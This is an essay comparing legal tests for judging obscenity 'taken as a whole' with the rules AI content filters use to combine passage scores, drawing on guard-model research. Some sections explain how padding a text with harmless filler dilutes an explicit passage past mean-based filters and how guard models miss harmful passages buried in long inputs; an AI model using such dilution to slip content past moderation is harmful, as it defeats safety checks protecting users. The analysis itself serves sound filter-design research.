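In July 1977 Hinson McAuliffe, a prosecutor in Atlanta, sent investigators into ordinary shops to look for obscene magazines. He gave them no written guidelines. They only had to establish that any offensive picture was unrelated to the magazine's text, a rough version of the function reading. At the airport newsstand an investigator looked through *Hustler* for about thirty minutes and three other magazines for five minutes in total, then arrested the manager.

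Several publishers sued, and one question in the resulting appeal was whether the January 1978 issues of *Playboy*, *Penthouse* and *Oui* were obscene. McAuliffe argued that a magazine was a "volume" made up of many "works", so a court should judge each article or set of pictures by itself. The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument, and all three judges agreed that under existing law each magazine was a single work.

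Judge Homer Thornberry relied mainly on precedent, since the Supreme Court had already considered magazines as wholes. He also argued that a magazine's editorial policy connects its contents. *Playboy*'s policy, "Entertainment for Men", covered an interview with Jean-Paul Sartre, gift ideas and photographs of naked women. This is a weak connection, because although the interview and the photographs had the same intended readers, neither helped anyone understand the other. A policy that broad could make almost anything part of a single work.

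Thornberry said that the test was not quantitative. He relied on *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction over the magazine *Eros* even though the trial judge had found only four of its fifteen articles offensive. Thornberry added that one obscene item could be enough if the publication as a whole lacked serious value and met the rest of the *Miller* test.

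He then found *Playboy* not obscene and the other two obscene. *Penthouse* had articles on American foreign policy and on Africa, and the magazine and its editor had won journalism awards, but he held that these could not make up for its photographs and explicit letters from readers. He cleared *Playboy* because it contained literary matter "in significant proportions". Thornberry's reasoning made quantity part of the test again, but he did not say how much more good writing *Penthouse* would have needed.

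Judge Phyllis Kravitch, who dissented in part, counted pages. She found patently offensive material on 24 of 219 pages in *Penthouse*, about 11%, and on 9 of 139 in *Oui*, about 6%. She counted a whole page if a single picture on it was patently offensive. She accepted that a page count alone could not settle the matter, and also considered how offensive the material was. In her view, neither magazine as a whole appealed to prurient interest, so neither was obscene, although she agreed that *Oui* lacked serious value.

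Judge Charles Clark voted with Thornberry but disliked the rule they applied. He asked whether one brilliant article on the arts outweighs explicit pictures of a couple having sex, and whether a series of pictures of extreme sexual violence against a child outweighs two average articles on politics or science. He thought nobody could answer, so publishers and police could not know what was legal. He wanted courts to judge a segment separately if its only link to the rest of the magazine was a claimed appeal to the same readers.

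The three judges were judging the same magazines and agreed about the unit of judgement. Kravitch differed from her colleagues partly in her view of local standards and partly in the weight she gave to the inoffensive pages. *Miller* contains no formula for how much weight such pages should get.

### Does the rule protect too much?

McAuliffe's lawyer, Larry Parrish, had already argued against treating magazines as wholes. In *The "Taken as a Whole" Standard to Determine the Obscene*, Parrish (1978) accepted that the rule rightly protects a book from being judged on passages taken out of context. But he complained that publishers used it to protect pornography, by binding obscene pieces together with respectable ones and claiming protection for the whole publication.

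In his view, a court should first ask whether the material before it is a whole. Several parts make one work only if a genuine theme connects them and they depend on each other for context. He wrote that "two wholes never equal one whole", even if a publisher staples them together. He used *Reader's Digest Condensed Books*, which put several books in one volume, to show that a binding does not always mark the limits of a work.

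The January 1978 *Penthouse* was another of his examples. It contained an essay on the Panama Canal that nobody could call obscene, so he thought it made no sense to charge the whole issue. He thought a prosecutor should charge the article on pages 171 to 177, a survey of sexual fantasies, and treat the magazine as the vehicle that carried it.

Wright similarly argued that selling an obscene short work glued to the last page of *The Brothers Karamazov* does not give it protection. If 20% of a publication is worthless and has no organic connection to the rest, a court may let the publisher choose between removing that part and losing the whole publication. Removing it would not harm the rest, because by assumption the two are unrelated.

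This is a good argument about anthologies and glued books. A reader can fully understand either the Panama Canal essay or the survey of fantasies without the other. Reading passages in context matters because context can change their meaning and effect, but here it changes very little.

Parrish's use of precedent is weaker. He took *Kois* to mean that each poem on a page must be judged alone, and said that "Sex Poem" drew none of its value from the poems around it. But the Supreme Court relied on both the poem's content and its placement among other poems. Parrish also reasoned that because the state may ban obscenity entirely, binding an obscene piece with other pieces cannot protect it. That assumes the court already knows the piece is obscene, which under *Roth* and *Miller* it cannot know until it has decided which whole the piece belongs to.

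English law comes close to the rule Parrish wanted. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, an article is obscene if its effect, taken as a whole, tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers. If the article consists of two or more distinct items, it is obscene if any one of them, taken as a whole, has that effect.

The leading case concerned *Oz*, an underground magazine whose editors had invited teenagers to help produce the "School Kids Issue" of 1970. On appeal, in *R. v. Anderson* (1972), Lord Chief Justice Widgery reasoned that a novelist may be unable to cut a passage without destroying the theme, and so is entitled to have the novel judged as a whole. He said a magazine publisher has much more freedom to choose what goes in, so a magazine must be judged "item to item" and is obscene if any one item is. The editors still won their appeal against the obscenity conviction, because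 the trial judge had misdirected the jury about the meaning of "obscene".

Widgery asked how much a publisher would lose by leaving something out, which is different from arguing that context changes meaning. The two approaches give the same result for most magazines, but they could give different results for a volume of poems by one author, where each poem is easy to remove but still affects how a reader understands the next.

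The choice between the English and American units can decide a case. Thornberry wrote that all three magazines, *Playboy* included, contained items that would be obscene standing alone. If an English jury agreed with him about even one of those items, *Playboy* would fail with the other two. (Thornberry had also found nothing patently offensive in *Playboy*, and it is hard to see how both statements can be right.)

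### A website has no covers

The longest argument about what counts as the whole concerned the Child Online Protection Act. Congress passed it in 1998, the year after the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on indecent material online. Commercial web publishers who made material "harmful to minors" available to anyone under 17 faced fines of up to $50,000 and up to six months in prison. A publisher who checked visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card, had a defence.

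The Act's definition of harmful material followed *Miller*, adjusted for minors. It required courts to take the material "as a whole" when judging its prurient appeal and its value. But the Act defined material as any "picture", "image", "article", "writing" or similar item. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a group of web publishers sued the day after President Clinton signed the Act, and the courts never let the government enforce it.

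The case reached the Supreme Court in 2002 on a different issue, whether local community standards could work on the internet. In a separate opinion, Justice Kennedy raised the "vexing question" of how to judge online material as a whole "when everything on the Web is connected to everything else". The whole might be one image, the page it appears on, the entire site, or a group of linked sites.

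His question matters even for the farm story. Suppose a literary magazine publishes it online. The story has its own page, the site holds 300 other stories, and a link at the bottom of the page leads to the author's site, where all the fiction is erotic. The explicit scene is 3% of the story and a tiny fraction of the magazine's site. If the linked site also counts, most of the "whole" may be erotica.

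In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, took up Kennedy's question. Because the Act listed pictures, images and writings individually, the court concluded that each one had to be treated as a whole by itself. It held that this rule was unconstitutional because the First Amendment requires courts to consider context, and it quoted the passage from *Free Speech Coalition* on the single explicit scene.

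Their main example was a sexual image in a collection of Renaissance art. The image might seem to appeal to minors' prurient interest when viewed alone, but not when viewed with the rest of the collection. A publisher could therefore face prison for one picture in a collection that was not prurient.

The judges also looked at real websites. A California Museum of Photography page introduced the museum's online exhibits with several photographs, including a nude by Lucien Clergue. The picture arguably met the Act's definition by itself, but on a page about photographers it clearly had artistic value. A Safer Sex Institute page explained in six steps how to use a condom. Three of its four drawings showed an erect penis, and each might count as harmful to minors if a court looked at it alone. But the text beside the drawings made it obvious that they were instructions.

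These examples show persuasively that context matters, but they do not settle Kennedy's question. For the condom drawings and the Clergue photograph, the surrounding page was enough context. The Renaissance image had to be seen as part of a collection, which might fill an entire site. The Third Circuit explained why a single image was too small a unit but did not say which larger unit was right.

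The government replied that the judges had misread the Act. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioner*, filed when the case returned to the Supreme Court, agreed that courts must judge material in context and argued that "as a whole" already meant that. The phrase came from *Roth*, where the jury instruction had required context. Older laws had also listed things individually, and nobody had taken such lists to rule out context. For instance, the New York statute that the Supreme Court upheld in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) covered "any description or representation" that was harmful to minors.

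The government's reading seems better. Congress had borrowed a phrase with a known meaning, and courts normally try to interpret a statute so that it is constitutional. Under the judges' reading, "as a whole" would also have little effect for a photograph, beyond stopping a prosecutor from cropping it.

The Department of Justice was vague, though, about what counts as the whole. It said there was no universal rule, but that the context would generally be the entire site, just as it would be the entire magazine in print. An explicit work of art on a serious art site should be judged with the rest of that site. A pornographer could not escape liability by adding quotations from Voltaire. If a site with varied contents invited visitors to "click for xxx pictures", the invitation would be an important part of the context.

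Each of these answers is sensible, but a publisher would have struggled to work out the next one from the earlier ones. The comparison with a magazine is also imperfect, because someone who buys *Penthouse* has the Panama Canal essay in hand even if he doesn't read it, while someone who follows a search result to one photograph may never see another page of the site.

The two sides also disagreed about a medical website that runs a column on sex every two weeks. The Third Circuit feared that the publisher could be liable for the column even though nearly everything else on the site was harmless. The government answered that a serious column would not be harmful on a medical site, and that if the column was pornography, the publisher would have to put only that column behind an age check. On the government's account, a court judges the column in the context of the site, but a ruling against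 the publisher restricts only the column. A mistake would therefore restrict less speech than it did in *Friede*, where the offending passages made it a crime to sell the entire novel.

The Supreme Court never settled the dispute. In 2004 it kept the Act blocked by five votes to four because filtering software installed by parents might protect children with less harm to free speech. The Department of Justice's *Mukasey v. ACLU*, a later petition in the case, notes that the court expressly declined to consider the other arguments. Stanford CIS (2008) recounts that, after a trial, the district court found filtering software less restrictive and more effective than the Act, and blocked the Act permanently.

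The government then tried to reopen the question of context. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008), the Third Circuit said its 2003 interpretation was still binding because the Supreme Court had left it untouched. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again in 2009, according to *ACLU v. Mukasey*, a summary by the Media Coalition, a free-speech group.

### One-third of a website

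A 2023 Texas law requires a commercial website to verify its visitors' ages if more than one-third of its material is sexual material harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3, under a more lenient standard than the one it had applied to the Child Online Protection Act. Justice Clarence Thomas thought Texas could reasonably regard sites with a higher proportion of sexual content as less suitable for children to visit on their own.

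The threshold is a simple proportion rule. Unlike the *Miller* test, it determines which sites must check visitors' ages, not whether their content is obscene. Adults who prove their age can still see everything on those sites.

A threshold for the whole site still requires someone to judge smaller units. Someone must decide which items are harmful to minors before calculating their share, and the Texas definition again requires taking the material "as a whole" when making that decision. The law also does not specify whether to measure the share in pages, files or minutes of video. A site with 100 explicit films of an hour each and 900 innocent clips of one minute each is 10% sexual by number of files and about 87% by running time.

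Twenty years earlier, the Third Circuit had criticised the Child Online Protection Act for covering sites on which harmful material was only a small part. The Department of Justice answered that if the limit were based on the "principal part" of a business, pornography sellers could evade the law by keeping the amount of harmful material just below the line. The Texas law has the same weakness, although its threshold is lower. If the share is measured by number of files, a site with 2,000 pornographic videos can avoid age checks by adding 4,000 videos of anything else.

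## Turning scores for parts into a verdict on the whole

The one-third limit in the Texas age-check law is a formula that divides the amount of sexual material by the total and compares the result with one-third. A filter that scores a text in fragments also needs a formula, because it has to turn dozens or thousands of scores into one decision. The usual formulas are simple, but they can produce opposite verdicts from the same scores. An engineer who chooses one is therefore also choosing an interpretation of "taken as a whole", or something close to one.

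Suppose a filter cuts a text into *n* equal windows of consecutive words, and a classifier scores each window separately, giving *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ. Story A is a longer version of the farm story, with 9,000 words in 60 windows of 150 words. The night with the auctioneer fills one window, which scores 0.95, and the other 59 score 0.02 each. Story B is the same length. It is suggestive throughout but never explicit, and each of its 60 windows scores 0.40.

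### Five rules and two stories

Under the maximum rule, the filter blocks a text if any window reaches the threshold *t*:

block if max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *t*

The count rule requires *k* such windows. If *c* is the number of windows that score at least *t*, the rule is:

block if *c* ≥ *k*

With *k* = 1 this is the maximum rule again. The proportion rule divides the count by the length of the text and compares the result with a limit *q*:

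block if *c* / *n* ≥ *q*

The mean rule has no cut-off for single windows and averages all the scores:

block if (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* ≥ *t*

The last option needs no aggregation. A classifier gives the whole text *x* a single score *g*(*x*), and the filter blocks the text if *g*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest score** | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| **Windows scoring 0.5 or more** | 1 (1.7%) | 0 (0%) |
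| **Windows scoring 0.3 or more** | 1 (1.7%) | 60 (100%) |
| **Mean score** | about 0.036 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum rule blocks A and passes B. With a threshold of 0.3, the mean rule blocks B and passes A. Because A scores as more sexual under the maximum rule and B does under the mean rule, no threshold would make the maximum rule block only B or the mean rule block only A.

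The count and proportion rules depend heavily on the cut-off for flagging a single window. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the flagged share of Story B from none of its windows to all of them, while Story A's share stays at one window in 60.

Engineers can also choose a compromise between the maximum and mean rules. *Provable Multi-instance Deep AUC Maximization with Stochastic Pooling* (2023) describes a smoothed maximum, calculated as τ times the natural logarithm of the average of exp(*s*ᵢ/τ). It approaches the maximum rule as τ nears zero and the mean rule as τ goes to infinity. At τ = 0.1, Story A scores about 0.54 and Story B scores 0.40. At τ = 0.2, Story A falls to about 0.22 and Story B stays at 0.40. This small change in τ, a setting few users will ever hear of, reverses the ranking.

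Which verdict on Story B is right depends partly on what 0.40 means. If the score measures how explicit a window is, B is a mildly sexual story throughout. But OpenAI defines its score as confidence that the content belongs to the category. If each window of B really had a 40% chance of being explicit, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was explicit would be

1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₙ) = 1 − 0.6⁶⁰

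which is practically 1. This formula has the name "noisy-or", and it gives Story A about 0.985. On that interpretation, a company that forbids any explicit scene ought to worry more about B than about A, and the maximum rule passes B. In practice the 60 scores would hardly be independent, since one author's style probably produced all of them.

### Which reading of the law each rule follows

Which legal test the maximum rule matches depends on how much text the classifier receives. If it receives each window alone, the maximum rule matches the isolated-passage rule, because nothing outside a window can affect its score. The *Bennett* jurors had the same task when they considered marked passages one by one. If the classifier instead receives the full story and scores each window in context, the maximum rule matches the harshest reading of "taken as a whole", under which any obscene part condemns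 the work.

The proportion rule has an obvious legal counterpart in Kravitch's page counts and the Texas law, but the count rule has no exact counterpart. The count rule allows a little more than the maximum rule does, and for texts of a fixed length it is equivalent to the proportion rule. The two differ when lengths vary, because the count rule treats three flagged windows the same in a short story as in a trilogy.

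The mean rule roughly measures how sexual a text is on average, which is often related to what the text is about. But a work's dominant theme may not match its average, as Wright's comparison with a ring and its gemstone suggests. A magazine that sells entirely on one explicit photo spread could have a very low mean.

No formula that combines separate scores can account for what a part does in the whole. Suppose Story A includes the swindle, in which the auctioneer uses the lowest bid that the sister let slip. In a second version, the later windows are changed so that he never uses the figure and the auction is fair. Those windows contain nothing sexual in either version, so they still score 0.02, and the window with the explicit scene is identical, so both versions produce the same 60 numbers. Any formula that receives only those numbers must return the same verdict for both. A judge who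 considered what the scene does in the story could allow the first version and condemn the second.

Most formulas also discard the order of the windows. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) treats this as a requirement and lists the maximum, the mean and noisy-or among the operations that meet it. Shuffling the 60 windows of Story A into nonsense would not change its verdict. Adding the order would not solve the problem of function, because the two auction stories also have the same order of scores.

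To judge a part's function, a filter has to combine more than scores. The same 2018 work belongs to a line of research in which a network uses learned weights to combine long lists of numbers describing each part before it reaches a verdict. Those lists could record that the lowest bid comes up in two places. A classifier that reads the whole text at once also has that information, but experiments would be needed to show whether it uses it.

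### One key on the keychain

In multiple-instance learning, a type of machine learning, a researcher has objects made of several parts, called bags of instances, and knows the correct label for each bag but not for its parts. The task is to learn from those bags how to label new ones. Someone who trains a filter on users' complaints about whole answers faces this problem, since a complaint rarely identifies the sentence at fault.

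Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, trace the field to a 1997 problem in chemistry. A molecule can fold into many shapes, and researchers believed that it would smell of musk if at least one shape fitted a certain target site. This became the standard assumption: a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. Writing ∨ for "or" and *y*ᵢ for the hidden label of part *i*, it is

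*Y* = *y*₁ ∨ *y*₂ ∨ … ∨ *y*ₙ

If each part is flagged when its score passes a threshold, then flagging the whole when any part is flagged is the same as applying the maximum rule. Foulds and Frank illustrate this with a keychain, which can open a door if any one of its keys fits.

They also point out that the assumption is asymmetric, so it matters which label counts as positive. American courts have applied it both ways, with "obscene" as the positive label in *Bennett* and, at least in principle, "valuable" in *Memoirs*.

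Many wholes do not qualify just because one part does. A picture shows a waterfall if some region of it shows a waterfall, but Foulds and Frank note that no single region makes a picture a beach scene, since sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be the open sea. They write that the standard assumption, that one positive part makes the whole positive, is "not guaranteed to hold" for documents cut into passages. Researchers have formalised alternatives, and *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) gives one that matches the count rule, in which a whole is positive if a concept occurs in it at least a set number of times.

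The standard assumption has a practical appeal for sexual images. Jin, Wang and Tan (2019), in *Pornographic Image Recognition via Weighted Multiple Instance Learning*, observed that the decisive content often fills a small part of a picture, while the bed, the room and ordinary skin fill the rest, so a classifier applied to the whole picture can miss it. They treated each image as a bag of regions and gave more weight to regions that overlapped more with a marked body part or sexual act. But they made the training regions two to three times the size of the marked part, because some surrounding context made recognition more reliable.

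The assumption causes problems when the person labeling the wholes reads in context. Suppose a trainer labels the novel from the earlier example acceptable and the pornographic magazine that shares two pages with it unacceptable. Under the standard assumption, the novel's label means that all its pages are acceptable, including the two shared ones. If the rest of the magazine is harmless filler, its label means that at least one of the shared pages is unacceptable. The labels then contradict each other, and the learner has to treat one of them as a mistake.

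### FineHarm and the benign answers it left out

The FineHarm dataset avoids that contradiction by excluding the cases that would produce it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built it to train a monitor that applies a count rule to tokens and can stop a harmful answer midway. They needed to know which words in an answer were harmful, but ordinary safety datasets label only the answer as a whole.

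The researchers collected more than 43,000 answers from an existing dataset and from a language model without the usual safety restrictions. Three moderation services voted on whether each newly generated answer was harmful. A language model then split the answers into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or harmless. In each harmful sentence, the researchers marked every noun, verb and adjective as harmful. They had tried two subtler ways of finding the harmful words but judged both unreliable.

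The finished dataset has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers, including 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts. These harmful answers average about 416 words, and the labels mark 46.0% of their sentences and 32.8% of their words as harmful. A rule that blocks an answer only when more than half of it is marked harmful would therefore pass an answer with the average share, even though the answer as a whole is harmful.

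The figure for words is less informative than it looks because it depends on how many nouns, verbs and adjectives the harmful sentences contain, and an innocent noun in a harmful sentence gets the same label as a slur. Both figures also cover harms of every kind, including hate speech and hacking instructions, so they do not show how much of a typical sexual answer is explicit.

One answer in the dataset resembles a magazine more than a novel. The user asked for some numbers in order, a poem about the ocean, steps for breaking into someone's email and a quick breakfast recipe, and the model supplied all four. The poem and the recipe don't make the hacking instructions less harmful, and the instructions could be deleted without damaging the rest. English law's item-by-item approach and the maximum rule both seem right for an answer like this.

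Li and colleagues generalise from such cases, assuming that harmful tokens exist only in harmful answers. To make the data fit this assumption, they kept a harmless answer only if the language model had labelled every sentence in it harmless. This filter presumably accounts for most of the drop from the 29,564 harmless answers they began with to the 16,245 in the finished dataset. If so, it removed thousands of answers that were acceptable as wholes but contained a sentence the model had labelled harmful, and those answers are the ones most like *Ulysses*. Some of these labels were probably mistakes, since the model had instructions to mark sensitive sentences as well as harmful ones.

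The assumption rules out a passage that is objectionable alone but acceptable in its setting. To label Story A consistently, a reviewer would have to call either the night with the auctioneer harmless or the whole story harmful. Augustus Hand's opinion that *Ulysses* contained obscene passages but was not obscene as a whole would count as a labelling error.

The training formula includes a consistency term that compares the verdict on the whole answer with the highest token score. It penalises the monitor for judging an answer harmful when no token scores high, but not for giving a high score to a token in an answer it judges harmless. The training data discourage the latter, because every word in a harmless answer is labelled "benign". A developer who wanted to allow for context could therefore keep the formula and change the data.

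The assumption causes few problems for instructions on breaking into an email account, since they work equally well inside a novel. For sexual content under a policy that allows explicit scenes in fiction, it decides in advance the disputed question of whether to judge the passage or the whole. A company that forbids all explicit scenes could use the assumption without contradiction.

Passages can be labelled with more context, but the labels become less certain. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) asked people whether passages from fan fiction needed warnings for any of eight subjects, which included death, violence and racism but not sexual content. Three people judged each of the 4,135 passages, which were five sentences long because single sentences were often hard to interpret. At least one person wanted a warning for 46%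 of the passages, a majority did for 23%, and all three did for 9%. Combining these votes raises the problem of aggregation before a filter has scored any passages. A dataset that labels a passage harmful if any one reader wants a warning would have about five times as many harmful passages as one that requires all three to agree.

### What length does to the rules

If an editor cuts Story A to the 10 windows around the explicit scene, its mean rises from about 0.036 to

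(0.95 + 9 × 0.02) / 10 = 0.113

With a threshold of 0.1, the mean rule would block the short version and pass the long one, although the scene is the same in both. The proportion rule behaves similarly, as the flagged share rises from 1.7% in the long version to 10% in the short one. Both scores are higher for the short version because it lacks 50 windows that dilute the scene in the long one.

Dilution can be appropriate, since a story with one explicit page in 60 is less sexual overall than a story with one in 10, but it is also easy to exploit. With a threshold of 0.1, a writer can get the explicit window past the mean rule by adding 11 windows of harmless padding, about 1,650 words, which a language model can produce in seconds. Padding doesn't help under the maximum or count rule, because extra windows cannot lower the highest score or the number of flagged windows.

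They can raise both, however, and this gives the maximum rule its own problem with length. Let *p* be the chance that the classifier wrongly flags a harmless window. The window passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, all *n* windows of a harmless text pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the filter wrongly blocks the text is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.001, or one error per thousand harmless windows. A text of 80 windows (12,000 words) then has about a 7.7% chance of being wrongly blocked, and a novel of 1,000 windows (150,000 words) has about a 63% chance. The novel's risk falls to 1% only if the classifier makes about one error per 100,000 windows. An operator can reduce *p* by raising the threshold, but the filter will then miss more of the scenes it is meant to catch.

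On the same assumptions, requiring two flagged windows instead of one lowers the chance of a wrongful block to about 0.3% for the 80-window text but only to 26% for the novel, so a fixed *k* that suits a chapter will not suit the whole book.

The independence assumption is doubtful for real books because neighbouring windows share characters, vocabulary and subject. If a classifier misreads one scene in a novel about a maternity ward, it will probably misread others. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) calls the assumption that parts within a bag are independent "very limiting" and irrelevant to many applications.

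Suppose that 1% of harmless novels have subjects that confuse the classifier, so it wrongly flags 10% of their windows and none in the others. The average error rate per window is still 0.001. The maximum rule now wrongly blocks only about 1% of harmless novels, instead of 63%, because the errors are concentrated in a few books. But anyone who writes one of those books is blocked nearly every time. The count rule gives them little protection, since a novel with 1,000 windows would have about 100 false flags.

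Unless errors in different windows are independent, the error rate per window gives only a range for the chance of a wrongful block. If each of *n* windows has the same error rate *p*, that chance lies between *p*, when the errors always occur together, and *np* (or 1, if *np* exceeds 1), when they never do. An operator who knows only how a classifier performs on short passages therefore cannot work out how often it will block a harmless novel.

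### When the classifier reads everything

A classifier that reads the whole text avoids multiplying errors this way and has the context that separate scores lack. But current guard models often miss a short harmful passage in a long text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations by hiding harmful prompts and answers of many kinds in Wikipedia text, at total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, they caught 76% of the harmful texts at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. The drop varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard, another openly available model, fell from 86% to almost zero.

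The researchers then padded the harmful passage to the same lengths with copies of itself instead of Wikipedia text. Detection fell much less, from 85% to 68%, so most of the original loss came from dilution, not length. In six of the models, they measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text contributes to the model's next step. Attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew. When the researchers let the models use only the harmful passage, detection in long texts rose from 48% to 70%.

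These whole-text readers behaved somewhat like a mean rule, although nobody had programmed them to. That is plainly a failure when the text hides a recipe for a weapon. A pass would be correct for Story A under a policy that allows novels with sex in them, but it would not show that the model had understood what the scene was for.

Some of the results suggest that it had not. In prompts of about 16,000 words, detection was 31 percentage points higher when the harmful passage was at the beginning or end than when it was in between, although position should have little bearing on a passage's function. Detection was also about 2 to 4 points higher when the surrounding text was on a related subject. Under the reasoning in *Kois*, a connection between a passage and its surroundings can help the publisher, but here it made a flag slightly more likely. However, the researchers had inserted the passages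 into articles that were unrelated or shared only a topic, so none of the passages served a purpose in its text, and the experiment could not test whether a guard model would recognise one.

General-purpose language models show a related weakness. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three fairly small models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. As the researchers added harmless sentences, the models found fewer of the harmful ones, and a larger share of their picks were wrong. Yet the share of sentences they picked stayed close to the share that was actually harmful. The models were better at estimating how much of a list was harmful than at identifying the harmful sentences, which would suit a proportion rule better than a maximum rule.

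Scoring the sentences separately produced the opposite error. In one set of online comments, about 11% were toxic, but Meta's Llama 3 model flagged 37%. The model's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless comments. If it wrongly flagged sentences at that rate and its errors were independent, the maximum rule would block 97% of harmless ten-sentence texts.

Chen and colleagues' simplest remedy for dilution is the maximum rule. They cut the long text into windows, run the guard model on each and block the text if any window fails. A version that chooses the window size based on the text's length raised the average F1 score across six guard models from 65 to 82 out of 100. F1 combines how much harmful text a filter catches with how often its flags are correct. But the share of harmless texts that the models flagged also rose, from 17% to 29%.

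With windows fixed at 64 words, wrongful flags rose from 22% for texts of four windows to 75% for texts of 512 windows. The formula for independent errors predicts a steeper rise. A rate of 22% for four windows implies a *p* of about 6%, which would make a wrongful flag almost certain well before 512 windows. The gap reflects more than correlation between errors. The harmless passages came from test sets that include deliberately misleading examples, while the researchers had screened the Wikipedia filler with guard models, so the added windows were easier than the original ones. The figures are also averages over six models with different error rates.

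Smaller windows led to more wrongful flags even when the text stayed the same length. Splitting harmless 32,768-word texts into 512-word windows led to wrongful flags on 35% of them, compared with 75% for 64-word windows. The smaller windows give the classifier eight times as many chances to make a mistake and less context each time.

Scoring a text in separate windows also misses harm that no single window contains. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes another guard model, argues that many risks emerge only across a long document or conversation, for example when someone's manipulative intent becomes clear gradually. Story B may present the same problem with sexual content. If its effect comes from 9,000 words of steadily building suggestion, a reader could reasonably call it more erotic than Story A, but a classifier that receives 150 words at a time could not detect that effect.

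## What sexual-content filters judge in practice

Filters in use judge anything from a single word to a request together with its answer. The best-known word-by-word filter removed pages from a model's training data and did not check any model's output.

### Words

In 2019 Google researchers built C4, a huge collection of web pages, to train a language model called T5. They discarded every page that contained any word from a public blocklist of about 400 obscene or otherwise "bad" words. This was in effect the maximum rule, with each word scored 0 or 1.

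The filter removed a page regardless of how often the word occurred or what sentence it was in. It would have removed a leaflet on breast examination because of the word "nipple", and a complete novel on a single web page because one character swore once.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, grouped a sample of 100,000 documents that the blocklist had removed into 50 clusters by subject. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample that the researchers read, 22% of the documents with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with the word "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents in African American English,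 compared with about 6% of those in White American English.

The 31% describes only the discarded pages. An operator would also want the false-positive rate, which is the share of acceptable pages that the list removes. People often quote the share of discarded pages that are mistakes as if it were the false-positive rate. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pages are not sexual, and a list discards 100 pages, 69 of which are not sexual. Then 69% of the discarded pages are mistakes, but the false-positive rate is 69/950, or about 7%.

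Two years after C4, a similar problem annoyed the players of *AI Dungeon*, a text-adventure game in which OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote much of the story. In April 2021 its maker, Latitude, added a filter against sexual content involving minors. Players complained that it also interrupted innocent stories, including one that mentioned an eight-year-old laptop. Presumably the filter reacted to the age without working out what was eight years old. Nobody can get an error rate from such complaints, because players post the mistakes and not the thousands of turns that go through. (Companies now have dedicated detectors for this kind of material, such as the tool announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* in November 2026.)

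Developers of newer classifiers train them on harmless text containing words that can suggest harm. For *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write harmless requests that contained words such as "kill". In one example, a programmer kills a hanging process and fixes a bug. A classifier trained on enough sentences like this can learn not to treat text as harmful because of the word alone.

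### Single messages

BingoGuard is a guard model that judges one message at a time, either a request or an answer to it, and rates how severe an answer is. Microsoft's severity definitions take some account of context. They classify sexual terms in education, medicine, science, history or news as safe, and a medical diagnosis or a personal account of sexual trauma with some graphic content as low severity. All of this should pass under the default setting, but an advertisement for a sex toy, which is classified as medium severity, should not.

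The auctioneer's scene in the farm story could be rated low as fiction, medium as an explicit description, or arguably high, because the definition of high includes detailed descriptions of sexual activity. In practice, the rating depends on the examples in the classifier's training data. Microsoft trained and tested the classifier in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so the rating of a Polish or Turkish novel is even less certain.

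Yin and colleagues drew partly on Microsoft's guidelines when they wrote their own scale. It covers 11 topics, one of them sexual content, and runs from level 0 for safe answers to level 4 for an extreme risk of harm. The two scales put similar content in much the same order:

| | Microsoft (text) | BingoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex education** | Safe | Level 1 |
| **Fiction with sexual content that is not extremely graphic** | Low | Level 2 |
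| **Advertisement for sex toys** | Medium | Level 3 |
| **Detailed description of explicit sex** | Medium or high | Level 4 |

Yin and colleagues describe level 1 as harmless for all audiences, including children, but place it above level 0, the level for safe content. Level 2, which "poses a risk of harm", includes mentions of books, films and sculptures with limited dirty talk or brief, non-explicit nudity, as well as a user's attempt to compile a blocklist of sexual words. Level 3 includes advertisements for both condoms and sex toys. An operator who blocked everything above level 0 would block sex education, and one who blocked level 2 and above would block much of what a public library holds.

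Seven considerations raise or lower the severity level on their scale, including whether an answer is educational or malicious, whether it is graphic, and whether it is harmful in every context or only in some. An answer that might be about cocaine or Coca-Cola is rated less severe because its meaning is uncertain. But this use of context does not require the classifier to read the text around a passage, which the whole-work rule requires a judge to do.

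Yin and colleagues also tested whether a guard model's confidence measures severity. They compared experts' severity labels for 988 answers with the probability that various guard models assigned to "unsafe". The two were only weakly related, and the models tended to be overconfident about the milder answers. An operator therefore can't expect to let mild love scenes through and stop hard-core ones just by raising the threshold on a confidence score. The classifier has to learn severity separately, as BingoGuard does.

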